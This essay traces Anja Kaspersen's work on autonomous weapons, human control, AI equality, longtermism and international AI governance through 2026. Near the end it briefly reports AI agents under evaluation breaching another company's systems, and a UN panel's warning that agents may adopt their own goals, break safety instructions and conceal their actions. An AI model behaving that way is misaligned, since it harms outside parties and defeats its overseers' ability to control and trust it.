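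A supervisor who stays awake can still fail by accepting the machine's answer too readily, which researchers call automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and tested whether advice from an AI system or a human analyst changed their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may differ among trained crews. The pattern suggests that operators given a short course on AI could become more credulous than those given none.

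Redesigning the person's role helps only up to a point. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo and colleagues (2025) used the mathematics of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In the weakest, a person only monitors the machine. In the second, the machine does all the preparation, and a person's answer to one final question decides the outcome. In the most demanding, the machine consults people repeatedly and uses their answers as it works. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically what the system did, and they warn against making the human a scapegoat. ICRAC's operator, who presses "approve" with no time to check the target, is in the second arrangement. In law, it is easy to identify who pressed the button, even if that person had little influence over the choice.

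Kaspersen pursued the question of training on a Carnegie Council podcast she hosted. In 2021 she interviewed Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automated machines. In a later episode with Heather Roff, a research scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, Kaspersen recalled that Cummings had been very critical of how few people were trained to operate such systems. Kaspersen agreed and called the shortage "a serious, serious security threat", according to the transcript. Roff added that Cummings, only partly joking, wanted every self-driving car painted hot pink so that she could see it coming and keep away.

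### Limits set before use

Supporters of meaningful human control have a good reply to the seven points, that control need not depend on anyone watching. Roff made this case to Kaspersen in June 2024. Roff had begun working in 2014 with Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control", to spell out what it required. She said their version never required a human in the loop, an expression she hates. It called for limits at three stages: testing and evaluation before a war, rules on targeting and use during it, and ways to hold individuals to account afterwards. She thinks the US standard of "appropriate human judgment" requires much the same but focuses more narrowly on sound engineering and correct use in the moment.

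Such limits can reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose a drone misidentifies one target in 20. If its commander allows it three attacks, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 14 per cent, and there can never be more than three. If the commander allows a thousand attacks, about 50 will probably be mistakes. Nobody has to react in milliseconds to enforce the cap. A commander can also confine the weapon to a stretch of sea with no fishing boats, or make it shut down after 20 minutes, before any can arrive.

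Limits like these largely deal with the points about attention, speed and distance, but not those about understanding and skills, because someone must know how the weapon behaves before choosing sensible limits. Roff herself described a severe shortage of people who can test these systems and an even worse shortage of people who can repair them near the front. She said that a machine trained in California and moved from a desert to a jungle will be "seeing things" that it has not seen before. The battlefield can also change after launch, and Roff included being unable to recall a weapon among the risks commanders must weigh.

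Kaspersen and Leins did not discuss limits on targets, area or duration. But their recommendation to involve experts throughout a system's life is close to Roff's three stages, and Kaspersen remarked during the podcast that Roff was describing "the life cycle aspect". She also repeated the essay's advice to ask first whether automation is appropriate, saying that "not every problem is an AI problem". The seven points are a strong case against relying on a supervisor alone, but a much weaker one against meaningful human control, which the essay tends to treat as the same thing.

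Kaspersen and Roff also agreed that traditional arms control was too narrow for this subject, though for different reasons. Kaspersen was concerned with power and who gets to define it. Roff's objection was practical. In 1944, she said, the Allies shot down German V-1 flying bombs by combining radar, a computer, anti-aircraft guns and shells that exploded when they came near a target. People switched the equipment on and loaded the shells, and the rest was automatic. Roff could not see how a treaty could prohibit weapons that choose and engage targets without also outlawing missile defence. This is a serious problem for a blanket ban, but less so for a treaty that lets armies keep such weapons and restricts how they use them.

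### Judgement, arms races and nuclear analogies

Kaspersen's guest the following month was Paul Scharre, the former US defence official who had criticised *Slaughterbots*. In the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), Scharre separated questions of fact from questions of judgement. With good data, a machine could probably learn to tell better than a person whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake. Whether they are a lawful target may depend on what they have just been doing and what is happening around them. Scharre expected such decisions to need people "for some time". AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so a rule that reserves for people the tasks machines do badly may not last. A rule based on who must answer for a death does not depend on how well machines perform.

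Scharre also warned that armies loosen limits set in advance. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused much anxiety after the First World War, yet the United States declared it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He thought people could use autonomous weapons lawfully, but that whether they would depended on how much a government wanted to.

According to the Carnegie Council's summary, both speakers cautioned against analogies with arms races and deterrence. Scharre made most of the argument. "We are not in an arms race," he said, citing the best estimates, which put AI at about 1 per cent of US military spending. Kaspersen welcomed his avoidance of the term, but thought AI could still produce some of the familiar patterns of escalation. She also said that they were both concerned about the limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, but that there was much to learn from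 how governments had controlled nuclear energy.

In her 2016 essay, Kaspersen had warned of an arms race but already doubted that deterrence would work with AI, so she had changed her language more than her reasoning. Scharre's figure of 1 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds. Roff put the US defence budget at $875 billion, and 1 per cent of that is nearly $9 billion a year, more than most countries spend on their armed forces.

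### The CCW talks since 2021

Scharre told Kaspersen that it was still unclear whether countries would agree on anything under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), given its consensus rule. In 2023 the treaty's members had already asked the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The November 2024 version included a prohibition on using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, as Digital Watch reports.

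That prohibition was gone by December 2025. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, and states "should" take several measures to secure it. They should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
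- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

People exercise most of this control before launch, as Roff described. A supervisor with a stop button is optional, because a self-destruct mechanism would be enough. The draft also called for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide interfaces that people can understand. Those measures address the essay's point about attention, but nobody yet knows how well they would work.

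Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not clearly forbid weapons that lack human control. It also objected that the chair had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. Similar wording was back by September 2026, when Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep it.

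That week delegates were also deciding where to put the word "human". Docherty wanted it before both "judgment" and "control". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that people exercised the control. Without that clarification, a government could argue that one computer checking another counted as control.

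The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but gave states enough to start negotiating. *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, was harsher and reported that phrases on human control and protection had been dropped.

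The report did contain an agreed description of LAWS, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Sari points out that in a military network one sensor may find a possible target, another part may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Kaspersen and Leins had made a similar point when they said that the loop was the whole system. If the system's parts change during a battle, it becomes harder to say whom to hold responsible for controlling it.

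The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules, and about 100 states wanted those rules to be legally binding, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the viewpoint of a group that campaigns for a treaty. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and settled for an "instrument". Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" this instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions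 had been removed.

States therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, whose messages Kaspersen used to read out in the same talks, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The half-empty view seems closer to the truth, because the GGE had spent three years working out what human control might require, and the conference then declined to promise any prohibition or restriction based on that work.

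Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to act outside the CCW, and some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be prepared to consider doing so. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could include a firm rule on human control, since no opponent could veto it. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the three that had just resisted binding rules probably would not join.

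## Proposals for governing AI, from 2021 on

After leaving the UN, Kaspersen wrote about AI well beyond weapons. Most of this work came from the Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI), which Kaspersen led at the Carnegie Council with Wendell Wallach, the Yale ethicist whose case for soft governance she had drawn on in 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*, the council describes AIEI as a "community of practice" that ran from 2019 to 2024. It produced podcasts and articles and held expert meetings, and its leaders wanted to give people who decide how to use AI a place to discuss the trade-offs. More than 40 people advised it, including Angela Kane and Michael Møller, both formerly of the UN, and Kobi Leins, who wrote the "human on the loop" essay with Kaspersen.

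### What "equality" meant

Kaspersen and Wallach wrote all five posts in the series "Mapping AI & Equality", which came out in January and February 2022. In the first, for the Carnegie Council, they named economic equality, political equality and equality of opportunity. In the second, also for the Council, they added unfair treatment and said that equality "is not an ideal or goal in all respects", since people differ in talent and wealth and societies mostly tolerate this. They wrote that people without a computer or an internet connection are at a disadvantage, but that AI plays no significant part in that inequality.

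*Mapping AI & Equality, Part 3* (2022) discusses inequality between people and machines. Claims that software decides better than people make it easier to hand over important decisions. People then lose authority and self-confidence, and companies may escape responsibility for what their systems do.

The series lists inequalities but does not define equality, and it has no rule for cases where AI reduces one kind of inequality and increases another. *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 4* (2022) gives examples of both effects. Face-recognition software used by police produces false matches, often at the expense of disadvantaged people. PULA, an African insurer, uses AI to help poor farmers, who register by phone for cover bundled with seed and fertilizer. Its software analyses cloud cover to find regions with too little rain, and farmers there automatically receive a voucher for the next season's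 seed. Nobody has to inspect a field, so the insurance is cheap enough to sell to smallholders.

Kaspersen and Wallach repeated the company's claim to have insured 5.1 million farmers and processed roughly 39 million claims. One of those figures must be wrong or mean something else, because that would be more than seven claims per farmer for a drought that comes about once a decade. Even so, the scheme is a good example of AI reaching people whom ordinary insurers could not serve. Kaspersen and Wallach were unsure whether such benefits justified the harm AI did elsewhere.

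The last post, *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 5* (2022), argues that investors collect the gains from automation, while the people who lose their jobs rarely get the new ones. Governments hesitate to intervene because companies tell them that regulation would stifle innovation. Kaspersen and Wallach also cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

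### Why ethics had changed so little

In the Carnegie Council's *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021), Kaspersen and Wallach gave three reasons why years of discussion about AI ethics had achieved so little. First, the discussions concentrated too narrowly on building and releasing systems, when many problems begin earlier, in conception, research and design. This left room for "ethics washing", in which a company deals with the easy questions to justify pressing ahead. Second, the discussions had little effect on practice, since rules remained unclear and a few people made the decisions in private. Third, the debate stayed among specialists, while the public learned about AI from films.

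Kaspersen and Wallach's remedies included more investment in public education, a "new dialogue" and a bigger role for the people affected. More dialogue seems unlikely to solve a problem of too much talk unless those people also get some power over the outcome. Kaspersen and Wallach recognized this, and complained that vulnerable groups were often included in theory but had no real part in decisions.

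According to the Carnegie Council's *Ethics and Fairness in AI* (2021), Kaspersen told an audience at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, that humans are in control, and that stories about technology following its own inevitable course serve people who want others to disengage.

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the pair returned to the question of power in the Carnegie Council's *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset* (2023), asking who wins and who loses as AI enters every part of the economy. They wrote that workers shared the gains of past industrial revolutions through better jobs and wages, whereas all the gains from automating a job now go to the owners of capital. Both claims are too simple. British wages lagged far behind output for decades in the early nineteenth century, and customers also gain if automation makes a service cheaper. It is still reasonable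 to worry that owners will take most of the gains.

The essay also describes "governance invisibility cloaks", guidelines that seem to address an ethical problem but in practice let companies avoid it. The "reset" in the title means rewarding companies for AI that extends what their employees can do rather than AI that replaces them. Kaspersen and Wallach asked what kind of tax would discourage replacement and what limits there should be on AI that manipulates people, but answered neither question. Their proposals later that year were about institutions rather than taxes.

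### The essay against longtermism

In September 2022, Kaspersen and Wallach attacked longtermism, which had become influential in AI policy, in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. They were responding to William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had just defended the view in a popular book, *What We Owe the Future*.

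They began with trade-offs. Spending a quarter of the world's resources on deflecting asteroids would be absurd, but spending nothing would be foolish too. Longtermism does not settle how much to spend, who should make the sacrifice or who should decide. Money for preventing future pandemics cannot also pay for treating diseases people have today.

The "Trojan horse" argument is about motives. Suppose a billionaire has invested in a technology that does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harm would cut profits, so the billionaire funds thinkers who worry about the distant danger. The public concludes that someone is dealing with the big problem and pays less attention to the immediate ones. Kaspersen and Wallach accepted that MacAskill meant well, but thought that AI developers and investors were using this strategy. They objected to similar language in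 *Our Common Agenda*, a manifesto by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, which proposed a "Futures Laboratory" to help states "enhance long-termism". They also regarded longtermism as a form of utilitarianism, and accused its promoters of using slogans to get round centuries of objections to that theory.

Longtermists have answers to most of this. MacAskill's book presents the long-term future as one priority among several, and he has stressed his uncertainty about which moral theory is right. He and his fellow Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended a strong version of longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. In reply to the charge that longtermism depends on utilitarianism, they argue that even someone who believes in moral duties and rights should accept this view when the stakes are enormous and helping the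 future breaks no serious duty. A critic can still deny that the stakes override what we owe to people now.

Some readers on an effective altruism forum thought the essay attacked an extreme position that few people promote. Others defended the essay, and one of them pointed out in *carnegie council misunderstands longtermism* that rich countries had paid for much of their climate work out of foreign aid budgets, so a new UN priority could well come at the expense of the poor. This seems right, and the trade-off argument is the essay's best.

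The argument about motives is weaker. A bad reason for funding an idea does not make the idea false, and publicity about extinction could just as easily bring stricter regulation. Concern about extinction also does not require much interest in distant generations. If a technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8 million.

### The framework of July 2023

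The institutional proposals began with two expert workshops in June 2023, which AIEI organised with the standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' professional body. UNESCO hosted one in Paris and ITU the other in Geneva. The workshops resulted in the Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), which has no named author. Kaspersen and Wallach took part in the workshops, and two days later they argued for the plan under their own names in the Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023).

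The framework has five components:

- A neutral technical organisation would work out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance around the world, and would keep reassessing them.
- A Global AI Observatory would collect standardised reports on AI systems in as close to real time as possible. It would publish an annual report looking two to three years ahead, and keep four registers: harmful incidents; new and expected applications; the testing, updates and use of each system; and the origins of data, code and models.
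- A governing body with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards. It might issue "technology passports", so that a system assessed in one country would not need a completely new assessment in the next. UN agencies could develop it together, with help from technical bodies such as IEEE.
- A set of assessment and certification methods would show whether an organisation meets the standards. The companies that develop AI systems could not carry out these assessments themselves.
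- Free technical tools, which the drafters called "regulation in a box", would help people audit AI systems. Companies would help to build them but have no final say over the rules.

The third register may be the most useful part. A small country considering an AI system for its hospitals could read what happened when others installed it, instead of relying on the seller. The drafters admitted that the plan "begs countless questions", including how to keep the new bodies neutral. One of those questions concerns IEEE, which helped produce a plan that would create work for standards bodies like itself.

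On 29 September 2023, Kaspersen and Wallach sent a longer package to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who had chaired the weapons talks when Kaspersen ran their secretariat. The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) contains the framework and three other texts. One is the abstract of a paper on soft law by Wallach, Anka Reuel and Kaspersen. Another is the detailed case for the observatory, written by Geoff Mulgan of University College London and five colleagues, not including Kaspersen. They modelled the observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Kaspersen wrote the remaining text alone, and the council published it separately a few days later as *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023).

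### Middleware

In computing, middleware is software that lets programs built by different people exchange data. Kaspersen wanted institutions that would similarly connect the rules for AI that countries, companies and standards bodies were each writing. A company can exploit the differences between these rules by moving to the country with the weakest rules. The institutions would work with the existing rules, without waiting for states to agree on a single set.

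No single organisation would run it, and existing bodies could take on some of the work and new ones the rest. Kaspersen listed 17 possible functions, several of which overlap with the framework. Some come from arms control. States and companies would declare what AI they were developing through a "declaration portal", and a regular assembly, like the conferences of a treaty's members, would discuss restricting dangerous uses even before there was a treaty. Independent "red teams" of experts would look for weaknesses in AI systems. Members would have to declare any involvement in AI development, and the membership lists would change every two years.

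The technology passport shows how the parts might work together. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Outside experts test it against agreed criteria, find that it misses 5 per cent of cases, and stamp its passport. A health ministry abroad that cannot afford its own trial reads the passport and buys the software. The hospitals then connect it to their patient records, which calls for another review and a second stamp.

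A year later, doctors notice that the software misses 15 per cent of cases on the hospitals' older X-ray machines. For every thousand patients with tuberculosis, that means 150 missed cases instead of 50. The doctors report this to the global incident database, whose staff check the claim. A neighbouring country that was about to buy the same software sees the report and asks for a test on its own machines first.

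So far the company has not been forced to do anything. That changes if the two countries pass laws forbidding hospitals to use medical software without valid passport stamps, because the company must then submit to review or lose those customers. If enough countries do this, a treaty could make the requirement general, and its negotiators would already have agreed criteria, trained reviewers and a record of failures. Kaspersen's "ultimate objective" was binding global rules with monitoring, verification and, where necessary, enforcement.

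The scheme would work poorly for software that changes quickly. If the company updates its product every month and a review takes two months, the stamps will always refer to an old version. Reviewers could require a new stamp only for major changes, but then someone has to decide which changes are major. Kaspersen left open who would settle such disputes, and asked whether the International Court of Justice or a new tribunal might have a role.

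### Coordination without enforcement

One objection to these proposals is that coordination changes little if nobody can compel a company or a state to comply. Companies with a lot to hide have little reason to fill in a register. Non-binding rules may even delay binding ones, because a government can cite them as proof that it has already acted. Kaspersen and Wallach had described much the same danger when they wrote about invisibility cloaks.

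In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen conceded that a treaty would be preferable and that some states consider soft law weak. But they argued that a treaty would take too long, and that only the governing body with enforcement powers needed one. The other components could start at once, and a later treaty could build on them. Soft law can also have some force, for instance when an insurer refuses cover or a journal refuses a paper. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a text that began without binding force.

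States adopted the Declaration in 1948, but the two binding covenants based on it took effect only in 1976, which makes it a less encouraging precedent than it looks. The weapons talks in Geneva are another warning, because states there still would not promise a binding instrument seven years after endorsing non-binding principles.

But these examples are about getting states to make binding commitments, and much of what Wallach and colleagues proposed does not depend on that. The health ministry in the example benefits from a shared incident report even if no treaty follows. Their approach works well for sharing information, such as warning a buyer about faulty software, but a register cannot stop a government or company that wants to build something dangerous and does not need customers.

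### What the UN has created since

The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which resemble parts of these proposals. Both grew out of *Our Common Agenda*, the manifesto that Kaspersen and Wallach had criticised for its long-termism. It led to a summit in September 2024, where states agreed on a Global Digital Compact that called for both bodies. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

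The panel has 40 independent experts and first met in March 2026. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first report, which was published on 1 July and covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which is the problem Collingridge described.

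The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. About 1,500 delegates attended, according to 每日经济新闻's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), and the agenda covered AI's impacts, gaps in countries' capacity, safety, and human rights and oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from discussing ethics in the abstract to putting it into practice, much as Kaspersen and Wallach had in 2021. The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to 王 and 陈's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026).

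The panel does some of what Mulgan and Kaspersen wanted from an observatory, since it assesses the science and reports to every government. In September it also published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached another company's systems. That was fast for a UN body but well short of near-real-time reporting. The dialogue is a place to talk, roughly like Kaspersen's assembly, but it has no mandate to restrict anything. Neither body issues passports, certifies AI systems or has enforcement powers. The UN has so far built the parts that place the fewest demands on companies and states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the leading AI powers are moving apart, and if they are, the UN is unlikely to build much more.

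The resemblance is not evidence that Kaspersen influenced the UN. Wallach and colleagues report that the July framework went before a UN council on AI and ITU's AI for Good summit, but this does not mean the UN adopted it. The IPCC was also a common model for such plans in 2023.

The findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also challenge some of what Kaspersen and Wallach wrote. In January 2023 they wrote that language models "can only give back to us what we have fed to them". The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but the danger is no longer only speculative. By late 2023 Kaspersen had herself moved away from the contrast in the longtermism essay. With Wallach and Reuel, she wrote that dividing AI risks into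 short-term and long-term had hindered public debate, and called for an organisation that would assess all these risks impartially.

It is uncertain whether governments will trust the panel to do that. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, thinks it must balance scientific independence against political legitimacy, and that such bodies lose authority when they fail. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. In her talk at CERN, Kaspersen had warned against describing technology this way. Salvaggio does credit the panel with one sentence attributing harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

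### From the Carnegie Council to IEEE

AIEI closed in 2024. One Carnegie Council list of Kaspersen's work ends with podcasts from that summer. By then she was also IEEE's director for global markets development in frontier technologies. According to her later Carnegie Council biography, she co-founded an IEEE programme on AI and innovation in the life sciences.

IEEE writes the kind of voluntary standards on which the 2023 proposals depend. Its AI standards and projects include one on security and trustworthiness in generative models and another on software that imitates empathy. Wallach and colleagues worried that industry and governments dominate much of the world's standard-setting, leaving little room for civil society. They thought IEEE handled this better than most, because its committees consist of experts rather than states and its voting rules make it harder for vested interests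 to take over. Kaspersen now works for IEEE, so others would be better placed to judge whether those safeguards work.
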